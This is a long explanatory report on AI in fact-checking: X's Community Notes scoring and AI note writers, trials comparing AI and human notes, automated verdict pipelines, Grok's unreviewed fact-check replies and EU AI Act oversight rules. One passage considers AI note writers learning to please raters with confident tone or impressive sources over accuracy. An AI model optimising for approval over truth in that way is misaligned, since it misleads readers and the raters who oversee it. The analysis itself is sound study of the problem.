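Until enough raters agree, a note's status is "Needs More Ratings" and only contributors to the programme can see it. Agreement changes the status to "Currently Rated Helpful", which makes the note public, or "Currently Rated Not Helpful". A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to become public and at least five to be rated not helpful. According to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, 88% of all notes still needed more ratings in October 2026, a share that had barely changed in three years. DiResta, who studies election rumours, wrote the article with journalists from Indicator,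 a publication about online deception.

Community Notes is a human-in-the-loop system, but no one person is responsible for the result, and volunteers can rate a note helpful without opening its link.

### How the score rewards agreement

X's algorithm looks for notes that appeal to people with different views, since a simple vote would let the larger political camp decide which corrections appear. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and places it on a scale. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative values correspond to the political left and positive values to the right.

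In a simplified version, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. For each note, the algorithm looks for the two numbers that best fit this equation:

rating = score + slant × viewpoint

Here are two invented notes with ten ratings each:

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Share of all ratings | Slant | Score |
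|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 helpful | 0 of 2 helpful | 80% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 helpful | 3 of 5 helpful | 70% | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Note A would win a vote, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to its slant, so Note B gets the higher score. X shows a note only if its score passes a threshold.

The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, which matters most when a note has few ratings. If the pull equals five extra ratings of 0, Note B's score falls from 0.7 to 0.47. With 50 ratings in the same proportions, it would be 0.64. (The real algorithm also allows for how generous each rater is, so actual scores are on a different scale.)

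This method is good at stopping one-sided notes. But because it measures agreement, it can let through an error that both camps find plausible or block a true statement that one camp rejects.

### How AI writers earn their place

A new AI writer starts by drafting notes that raters don't see, and software checks the 50 most recent. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier that screens for harassment and abuse. Another model scores each draft on how likely raters are to think it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the drafts must score above the 20th percentile of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

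None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A draft giving the wrong closing time in neutral language, with a working link to the county's website, could pass all of them. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the process by June 2026, 32 published notes for rating and 19 were still active. Only five failed the test for opinion. Most of the others that dropped out either never submitted 50 drafts or passed and then published nothing.

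After admission, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

(helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + still waiting)

With 12 helpful notes, 2 unhelpful ones and 86 waiting, a writer has a hit rate of 10%. The quota rises steeply with success:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A writer also can't submit more notes in a day than five times its recent daily average, unless that limit would be below five. Its quota drops to five notes a day if raters find three of its last five rated notes unhelpful, and to two if they find eight of its last ten unhelpful.

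Writers whose notes are rated helpful also get access to longer lists of posts. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, all with strong demand for a note, but half are more than ten hours old when they appear. The longest has about 24,000 posts a day, with a median age of three hours. To use it, a writer needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over the previous 90 days.

### Rationing the raters' attention

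AI can draft notes far faster than volunteers can rate them. The quotas limit how many notes reach the raters, and X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, applies further filters. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Versions of Grok then draft notes, and other models reject the weaker ones. For posts with pictures or video, one of these checks compares the media with screenshots of the cited source, which could catch a misattribution such as a real photograph credited to the wrong event.

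Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 displayed. It checks for new ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if they look bad. Deleted notes still count against its quota but no longer take up raters' time. Miller and colleagues report that, as a result, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed while using only 22% of the ratings.

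These savings can mean fewer notes on disputed claims. A model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note may skip those on which raters rarely agree, because an accurate note that divides raters can lower a writer's quota much as a poor one does. Suppose an established writer has a hit rate of 20 in 100, then adds 50 accurate notes on contested election claims. If all 50 get enough ratings to count but raters don't agree that any of them is helpful, the writer's hit rate falls to 20 in 150, or 13%, and its daily quota drops from 500 notes to 150.

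More ratings alone would not solve this, because 46% of the notes still waiting in June already had at least ten ratings, but without enough agreement among raters. The other 54% had fewer than ten.

### A field trial on live posts

Li and Bakker, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and, if so, drafted it. GPT-5-mini skipped about 29% of the posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and about 7% for lack of evidence. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

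X displayed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes, but the two kinds were not written under the same conditions. People could write a note at any time, while the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts that received both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

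Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings instead of final outcomes, allowing for differences between notes and between raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters gave them a similar advantage. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. On this estimate the right was close to indifferent, although the study describes AI notes as more popular across the political spectrum. The right's response matters because Community Notes requires agreement between the two sides.

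The other correction kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged all the competing notes. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. When Li and Bakker ran X's scoring algorithm on these ratings alone, AI notes had an average score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. The difference in how many AI and human notes X would have displayed was too small to be reliable. In a separate comparison of pairs, raters gave the AI and human notes the same rating 71% of the time. When they had a preference, they chose the AI note 54% of the time.

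The AI notes had a real but small advantage with raters. Some bias may remain, because nobody knows what order people read the notes in, and reading one can affect how a person judges the next.

Among raters who had reservations about a note, 37% said it was unnecessary when an AI had written it, compared with 26% when a human had. The AI sometimes took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally. Notes on such posts are false alarms, and they use up raters' time even when they are accurate.

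### Why the comparisons disagree

R Street, an American think tank, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 for *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). It concluded that AI writers outperform humans, but also found that the most common complaint about AI writers' notes was that they were unnecessary. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that raters seem to find AI and human notes helpful about equally often, with large differences between AI writers. Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers* (May 2026), which studied all the AI writers on the platform, found that their accuracy was mixed.

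These findings can all be correct, partly because success rates depend on which notes the researchers count:

| Source | Notes counted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | All notes by one AI writer | 13.1% |
| Li and Bakker | All human notes on the same set of posts | 18.0% |
| Miller and colleagues | Human notes with at least ten ratings or a final verdict | 10.4% |
| DiResta | Notes by X's own AI accounts, including deleted ones | about 9% |

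Deleting notes can greatly change a writer's measured success rate. If a writer submits 1,000 notes, deletes 400 and gets 90 displayed, its success rate is 9% of the notes it submitted but 15% of those that remain. Leaving out deleted notes therefore makes this writer look much better than a person who leaves failed notes in place.

X's software searches for posts where a note is likely to succeed, while people write about posts that bother them. A comparison of AI and human notes across the whole platform therefore reflects both the quality of the notes and the difficulty of the posts. Li and Bakker avoid most of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but their study covers only one AI writer, which others have since outnumbered.

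The largest disagreement is over what counts as good performance. X's public data show whether raters found a note helpful, but someone has to check the evidence to determine whether it was true. An AI writer could get better ratings than human writers and still have a mixed record on accuracy.

### Who writes the AI notes

*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that the most prolific contributor in November 2025 was already an AI account. It had written 1,143 notes since 1 September, and raters had found 174 of them helpful. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

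X itself ran the accounts that wrote most of the AI-written notes. This became clear after its engineers published their paper and code for the Community Writer. In October 2026, DiResta and her co-authors reported that six accounts using this software had written more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all visible notes in September.

X says its AI writer uses the same public interface as everyone else and has to earn its quota the same way. But outsiders must pay for Grok or for access to X's data, both of which X's engineers can use for free. This is a considerable advantage because the evidence for a correction is often in another post on X. Mahadevan points out in *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* that Grok can read the full thread under any post in a way no other model can. X's accounts are also usually the first AI writers to reach a post, so their notes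 have more time to collect ratings.

Raters still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only from those already written. Between 2 and 29 June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no human-written note at all. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may often be true, but some people may never have noticed the post, or may have given up competing with AI note writers.

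Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. X has now regained much of its influence over them, and its owner, Elon Musk, is also one of the people whose posts may need correcting. Outsiders can check for bias unusually well because X publishes the notes, the ratings, the scoring algorithm and the writer's instructions. Li and Bakker were able to rerun the algorithm on ratings they had selected. Outsiders cannot run similar checks on the Home Office's asylum summaries. But bias could also come from the training of X's customised version of Grok, where it would be harder to find.

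### Does "helpful" mean accurate?

The best evidence that volunteer ratings select accurate notes is a 2024 study of notes about covid and vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate. But these notes appeared before X allowed AI writers, and raters could consult authoritative sources on the subject. The result may not hold for a new rumour about a ballot count.

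AI writers may also weaken the link between helpfulness and accuracy. *Everything that could go wrong with X's new AI-written community notes* quotes a 2025 X research paper's warning that "highly polished but misleading notes could be more likely to pass". X trained its customised Grok on what raters had found helpful, and other models in the system predict what raters will like. This should make the notes more accurate as long as raters reward accuracy, but if they also reward a confident tone or an impressive source, the software will learn to supply those too.

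The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's trial suggest that this concern is realistic. Raters preferred the AI notes for their sourcing and tone but did not find them more accurate. People who liked a note were more likely to praise its sources if AI had written it (58%, compared with 51% for human notes) and slightly more likely to praise its neutral language (48% and 46%). But people who had reservations called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%).

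Good sources make a note more likely to be right, and the sites cited by the AI had better credibility ratings on average. But a reputable link can also make people less careful. A rater who doesn't follow the link is in much the same position as the lay volunteers who saw only a model's explanation and missed most of the wrong answers about threatened animals.

Journalists have found errors in AI-written notes, and raters kept several of those notes from being approved. CJR describes false notes that raters voted down, and one about a video of a "No Kings" protest that never won approval. That note still misled people because contributors can see notes awaiting approval, and a screenshot of it spread separately. Someone who sees a screenshot may not realise that the note was only a proposal.

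These cases show that raters catch some errors, but not how many they miss. Later ratings can remove a false note after it becomes public, which is why the status includes the word "Currently", but people who have already read the note may never learn that it was removed. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker report how often visible AI notes are false. If inaccuracies were as common in notes by X's writer as in the covid study (3%), about 110 of the 3,600 notes it got displayed in June would have contained one.

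Independent checks of a random sample of visible AI notes would give a better answer. If checkers examined 300 notes and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of visible AI notes contained one. They would need to work from the evidence without seeing the ratings. They would also need to count serious errors separately, because a wrong polling time can stop people from voting, while a wrong date in a celebrity's biography rarely matters.

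X could also plant false notes among those awaiting ratings and count how many are approved. Blocking the planted notes from publication would make this safer than planting errors in police reports. It still wouldn't be entirely safe, as the "No Kings" screenshot shows, so X would have to choose harmless subjects, tell raters afterwards and delete the notes quickly.

### How the 93.1% figure was calculated

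The programme can also fail by leaving a false post without a note. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that Community Notes had "failed to flag 93.1% of false claims related to the US midterm elections". The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) quotes this and adds that 13 posts carried notes, but doesn't give the total number of posts NewsGuard examined.

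The percentage actually refers to posts, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear. If 13 posts were the remaining 6.9%, the sample contained 188 or 189:

13 / 0.069 ≈ 188

Those posts repeated 27 false claims, of which 23 had no note on any sampled post. The failure rate counted by claim is therefore 85%, which is still very high. The 93.1% rate instead measures how often someone looking at one of the posts would have found no correction.

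Neither figure is an estimate for all false election posts on X. NewsGuard's *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* follows claims that the company has already identified as false, and EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) says that the tracker doesn't give the sample size for the separate review of notes. The sample may also make the programme look worse than it is. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that users are more likely to delete a misleading post once it has a note, and a deleted post can't appear in a later count. Some of the 175 or so posts without a note may have received one afterwards.

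Earlier counts were similar but less extreme. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) found no accurate visible note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%). The difference doesn't show that the programme has got worse since then, because the two organisations chose different claims and posts. In a one-day sample from the 2024 election, Indicator found a helpful note on 29% of the posts that could be fact-checked, which is roughly the programme's recall for that day. Only 67% of the helpful notes were on such posts, which is roughly its precision.

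### Why more notes don't always help

AI writers have greatly increased the supply of notes, and X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. But notes on the most divisive claims often lack enough agreement among the volunteers who rate them.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The claim came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while it was updating the count. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that contributors wrote 60 notes about the claim, 51 of them accurate. Many received plenty of ratings, but none became visible. Another note, whether written by a person or an AI, would probably not have become visible either.

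DiResta later built an AI writer for the midterms and approves each note before it goes to the raters. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), she explains that finding evidence was harder than she expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often respond to rumours on social media, where her software can't always read them. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. A claim about polling hours is fairly easy to check if the official page is accessible, but a video of an election worker doing something that looks odd is much harder, because someone who knows what happened has to explain it first.

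Even a simple correction can get details wrong. One false post in NewsGuard's review claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. A note saying that voters there never need identification would also be false because, as EconoTimes points out, both states may ask some first-time voters for it. A careful writer would say that most voters there don't have to show identification but are allowed to.

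Delays in displaying notes add to the harm. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). EconoTimes describes a study in *Nature Communications* that followed 237,180 fact-checked cascades of reposts on X from October 2022 to June 2024. Displaying a note reduced a post's later spread by an average of 61.2%, but reduced total engagement by only an estimated 14.9%, probably because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. The effect was smaller for political posts and for accounts with large followings. Musk, who had 241.5 million followers, had advanced at least four of the false midterm claims NewsGuard counted, and none of those posts carried a note.

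## Automated verdicts on breaking claims, compared with professional fact-checkers

Software can judge a claim much faster than the volunteers who rate Community Notes, but on the first day of a story, evidence is scarce and keeps changing. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) tested software under these conditions in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. They hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, over six days.

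### From a claim to a verdict

The software, RealTiCheck, searches the web for news about a claim. Filters can then remove documents that are irrelevant or not from mainstream news outlets. A language model classifies each remaining document as supporting the claim or not, and the system calculates the share that support it. If the share reaches a set threshold, the verdict is "supported". Otherwise it is "not supported", which covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody has confirmed yet.

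Arya and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A system with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the supported claims has an F1 of 0.18. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. On existing test sets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81.

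Using only mainstream news sources improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two filters probably fix mostly different problems. The relevance filter helps more, presumably because an article about something else counts as one that doesn't support the claim. If four relevant articles all support a claim and six irrelevant ones are included, the share of supporting articles drops from 100% to 40%. In an emergency, the mainstream filter could exclude the first accurate report, which may be on a council's website or in a small local paper.

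Other work also finds that the choice of evidence matters. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. The models struggled to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings each claim had received, but did better with curated evidence. NewsGuard's public chatbot also relies on curated evidence, answering only from about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's journalists have rated as generally reliable (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*). The journalists therefore judge the sources before anyone asks a question. This should keep out hoax sites, but a reliable newspaper can still get a story wrong in the first hour.

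Counting documents also has a weakness, because a mistaken agency report copied by five newspapers counts five times. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that instead merges the evidence into a single analysis and searches again if there isn't enough. Using a model with only 4 billion parameters, it got 76.4% of verdicts right on AVeriTeC, the test set of real-world claims. That figure isn't comparable with RealTiCheck's scores, which use a different measure. A merged analysis can in principle give one official statement more weight than five copies of a rumour, but unlike RealTiCheck, it gives an editor no simple number to adjust.

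### How closely it matched the professionals

At a threshold of 75%, RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts had a precision of 0.88, meaning the professionals would have disputed about 12 of every 100 claims it called supported. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims.

The second figure, an F1 of 0.83, is possible only if precision and recall were both at least 0.71, so at the lower setting at most 29 of every 100 "supported" verdicts were wrong. If precision was no higher than at the 75% setting, as one would expect, recall was at least 0.79, meaning that the system recognised roughly four fifths or more of the claims that the professionals considered supported.

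Arya and colleagues were surprised that relying on a simple majority of documents often did worse than using a chosen threshold. One possible reason is that many articles about a new event do not mention the claim being checked. A claim that only a third of the relevant articles support may well be true, because the others may have been published before anyone knew.

RealTiCheck reached an F1 of 0.87 on the claims where the professionals' verdicts were unanimous. This is not much higher than 0.83, which suggests that disagreement among the professionals explains only a small part of the system's errors. Outside an experiment, such disagreement is hard to see because fact-checkers seldom check the same claim. Arya and colleagues cite a study that could match only 6.5% of claims between Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, from 2016 to 2022.

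There are two reasons for caution about these scores. First, the sample is small. If 60 of the 174 claims passed the 75% threshold, for example, the true precision could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%, and six days cover only a few big stories. Second, the professionals also had only the evidence available at the time. The scores therefore measure agreement with an informed opinion on the day, and later evidence could prove both the automated verdicts and the professionals' verdicts wrong. Judging the same claims again a month later would show how often that happened.

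Rating schemes also differ in how they treat doubtful claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, raters mark a claim "false" only if it is clearly contradicted and "true" otherwise, even if it is ambiguous. A rumour that no outlet has confirmed or denied would be "true" under that rule and "not supported" under RealTiCheck's. The NewsBench rule is reasonable for scoring a chatbot, where the aim is to avoid unfairly marking answers as wrong, but it would be a bad rule for telling the public what to believe during a flood.

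### Who bears the cost in an emergency

Suppose a fire at a chemical plant has contaminated a town's water. Two claims are spreading, and RealTiCheck finds eight relevant articles about each. The first claim, that people in the Eastfield district should not drink tap water, is true. Only three articles support it, because the other five appeared before the test results. The second claim, that Hill Road is open for people leaving town, is false. Five articles support it because they repeat a police statement made before the road closed.

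| Support needed | Water warning (true, 3 of 8) | Road open (false, 5 of 8) | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Supported | Supported | Drivers who take Hill Road |
| More than half | Not supported | Supported | Drivers and Eastfield residents |
| 75% | Not supported | Not supported | Eastfield residents who drink the water |

In this invented case, a majority vote gets both claims wrong. Each of the other two settings gets one right, and which one is used determines who is put in danger.

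Arya and colleagues suggest tuning the system to avoid false positives in routine work and to maximise recall during high-stakes events. For "supported" verdicts, higher recall means a lower threshold, which protects the people in Eastfield but puts the drivers at greater risk. Setting the threshold by the kind of claim might be better, because wrongly believing a warning usually wastes some time, while wrongly believing a reassurance may do much more harm. With a threshold of 25% for warnings and 75% for reassurances, both verdicts in the example are correct. This wouldn't always work, since a false warning can send people from a safe place into a dangerous one, and hoaxers could learn to phrase their claims as warnings.

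A newsroom could also use both thresholds and send everything in between to a fact-checker. Both claims about the fire would then go to someone who could phone the water company and the police. pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen* describes a similar purpose for the software, which is to let fact-checkers concentrate on claims that need more judgement and experience. This checking takes staff time, and the public has to wait for the results. If most claims on the first day fall between the thresholds, fact-checkers may not be able to clear the queue in time.

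### Software that finds claims for people to check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used machine learning since 2016. Its *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that the charity's tool for health videos looks for claims worth checking but does not decide whether they are true. The tool ranks passages that make specific claims, give specific advice or use emotive language. Fact-checkers then watch those parts of the video and decide whether to check anything.

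In 2025, the newsletter News Machines reported that the wider system took in more than 300,000 English sentences a day from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and Parliament, for a team of 15 full-time journalists. Keyword lists picked out topics such as asylum or energy, and a model ranked the claims by how much they deserved attention. Claims that affected many people and contained something measurable ranked higher than personal experiences and predictions, which nobody can check. The ranking once brought up a newspaper's misreporting of a prostate cancer study. Full Fact contacted the study's author, who got the newspaper to issue a correction.

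Another tool looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has recently checked. It compares about 10 million pairs of sentences each day and finds only dozens of genuine matches, so it needs a very low rate of false alarms. If it wrongly matched one pair in 100,000, journalists would get about 100 false matches a day along with the real ones, and at one in a million they would get about ten. David Corney, Full Fact's senior data scientist, says that even people find it hard to decide whether two sentences make the same claim.

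When the tool works, a journalist has already done the hard part, which is checking the original claim, and can act on the repeat at once. Full Fact has used it to ask members of Parliament to correct a misleading claim about migration. But matching can't help with a claim that nobody has checked, such as one about the closure of Hill Road. The tool can also rank an important claim so low that no journalist reads it, and nobody will notice the omission unless someone samples the low-ranked claims.

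### Eighty-two photographs overnight

Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, goes much further in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026). He describes an AI agent that he tuned on about 200 examples and then ran unsupervised overnight on 82 new photographs from X. He went through the results in the morning.

One post claimed to show Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found an announcement that this version would not go on sale until June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress, the agent found the original photograph from a film set in Melbourne, where he was wearing a T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. It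 matched the two images by the paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall.

The agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies' AI tools add to their images, so Caulfield checked a few pictures for it himself, which took about 30 seconds. One showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened. The watermark revealed that someone had made or edited the picture with AI, but not which part. Kennedy did wear a brace, so a simple verdict of "fake" would have misled people about that. Historians of his medical care dispute the post's claim that the brace caused his death.

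Full Fact's statement to News Machines that "no model, generative or conventional" can reliably judge truth now looks too broad, at least for photographs. But Caulfield's evidence is a set of good examples chosen by the person who built the agent, and he doesn't report how many mistakes it made. Even if all 82 checks were free of serious errors, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 4%. He says the work needs human validation, and predicts that every fact-checker will be supervising a process like this by mid-2027.

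How long validation would take depends on who does it. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked Norwegian newspapers, some of which help to fund his research centre, about checking AI output. At *Bergens Tidende*, where reporters check AI summaries of their own stories, an editor estimates that a check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write a summary by hand. Those reporters already know the story, whereas a fact-checker who opens an overnight batch did none of the research and would have to follow the links and repeat some of the searches to find out what the agent missed. Full Fact's division of work avoids this problem, because the person who publishes the verdict has also done the checking, but it covers far fewer claims.

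Software can do part of the review. Some Norwegian newsrooms share a system in which one model suggests headlines and search terms and a second model checks them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions before any journalist saw them, and journalists checked the rest.

### Answers that nobody reviews

People who ask a chatbot about a rumour usually get an answer that no one has reviewed. In a test published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Several models repeated misinformation, sometimes after Full Fact had already published its own checks online. The test used falsehoods that were already fooling people, so chatbots probably do better on ordinary questions. But people are also most likely to ask about those falsehoods.

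On X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found 447,083 posts asking Grok for a fact-check between March and September 2025, according to Indicator's report on their working paper. Counting other wordings and a second chatbot, Perplexity, they estimate almost 1.4 million requests, some of them jokes. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that people mostly use Grok to get information and verify posts, and that few of the posts they verify are also corrected by volunteers.

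*Fact-check?* (2026) shows how much more often Grok responds than the volunteers do. The study followed 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about:

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30,390 answers | No note of any kind on 84.4% of the posts |
| Typical delay | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, for notes that X displayed |
| Review before publication | None | Ratings from volunteers |

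There were about 30 Grok answers for every post with a displayed note, which implies roughly 1,000 posts with notes. On most of the other posts Grok answered, its reply may have been the only check that readers saw. Versions of Grok also draft notes for X's own AI writer, and reviewers check those notes but not Grok's replies.

Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which displayed notes rarely do. Posts that Grok judged true received 50.7% of all the likes in the study, while posts with a displayed note received 5.3%. Confirmation is useful when people doubt a real warning, but a wrong verdict of "true" can endorse a popular falsehood that volunteers would probably never have endorsed.

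Grok may be reducing human review as well. In another working paper, which Indicator describes, Zhou and Hou projected participation in Community Notes from the three months before Grok joined X. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection over the next three months. Other changes at X might explain some of this. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall in proposed notes but say their data don't prove that Grok caused it.

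### When a chatbot should decline to answer

A chatbot that doesn't know whether a claim is true can say so or guess. Suppose a right verdict does an amount of good *b*, a wrong one does an amount of harm *h*, and no verdict does neither. If the chance of being right is *q*, giving a verdict is worthwhile when

*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *h*, or *q* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times as great, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Choosing this cutoff is like choosing RealTiCheck's threshold, except that a chatbot's user usually can't see or change it.

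Models with the same accuracy can differ in how often they decline to answer instead of giving a wrong verdict. For example, two hypothetical chatbots each judge 70 of 100 claims correctly. On the other 30, the first gives 18 wrong verdicts and declines 12 times, while the second gives 3 wrong verdicts and declines 27 times. They score equally on a test that counts only right answers, but 20% of the first chatbot's verdicts are wrong (18 of 88), compared with 4% of the second's (3 of 73). The second is much safer for public use, although people will find it less satisfying. A company that judges its chatbot by how many questions it answers will tend to end up with one like the first.

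Declining to give a verdict can also mislead people, because a reply that "this is unclear" can make a baseless rumour sound as if it might be true.

### What a wrong verdict does to readers

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (*PNAS*, 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. The model correctly labelled most of the false headlines, but its checks did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

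Current models make fewer mistakes than the version of ChatGPT used in that experiment. But Irons and colleagues' experiment with lay volunteers suggests that people may be no better at resisting the mistakes that remain.

*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a newer study that measured trust instead of belief. Researchers showed 291 Americans six headlines in simulated social media posts, some with labels from an AI fact-checker and some from human ones. Participants trusted the two about equally overall, but thought AI was better at spotting suspicious wording and humans were better at piecing together evidence. If that trust carries over to belief, a wrong AI verdict could mislead people about as much as a wrong human one, and chatbots give far more verdicts than fact-checkers do.

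The participants also preferred a verdict with an explanation to one without. An explanation that cites a source against the post should help readers catch errors more than one that calls the post's phrasing suspicious, because readers can open the source and check whether it contradicts the post. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told McVerry that collaboration between humans and AI would be ideal, but that the volume of misinformation will force some fact-checking to become fully automatic.

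Arya and colleagues cite research showing that professional fact-checks can reduce false beliefs for weeks, and that warning labels work even on readers who distrust fact-checkers. If the effects of wrong verdicts last as long, correcting the chatbot won't be enough, because the people it misled have no reason to ask again. But a chatbot's operator often knows who asked and could send them the correction. On X, Grok could post the correction under its original reply, where at least some of the other readers would see it.

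## What European Union law requires of human reviewers

In most of the earlier cases, each organisation decided for itself how much checking to do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, limits that freedom. It requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it requires a label on some AI-written text that nobody has reviewed. The labelling rule has applied since August 2026, but the oversight rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

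### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's part is in Article 14. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
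- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system

For a tool that summarises interviews, the third ability could mean linking each statement to the transcript, but the Act doesn't specify this.

The second requirement, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest because a caseworker can know about the bias and still accept a wrong summary. A provider might comply just by showing a warning on the screen. The provider also has little control over some causes of the bias, such as heavy workloads.

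The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. "Support" could include enough time to read a 50-page transcript, but Article 26 doesn't mention time.

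The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although a law can exempt policing and asylum work from this rule where it would be disproportionate.

### Three tools and the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Three tools like those in earlier sections would fare differently:

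| Tool | On the list? | Possible way out |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises asylum interviews for officials | Yes, point 7(c), on examining asylum applications | The exemption for preparatory tasks |
| Helps a judge research facts and law | Yes, point 8(a), on assisting judicial authorities | The same exemption, if it only supplies general references |
| Fact-checks news | No | None needed |

Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to check the output. The British government's main defence of its asylum tool, that caseworkers still read all the evidence and make the decision, would therefore not be enough to keep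 the tool out of that class in an EU country.

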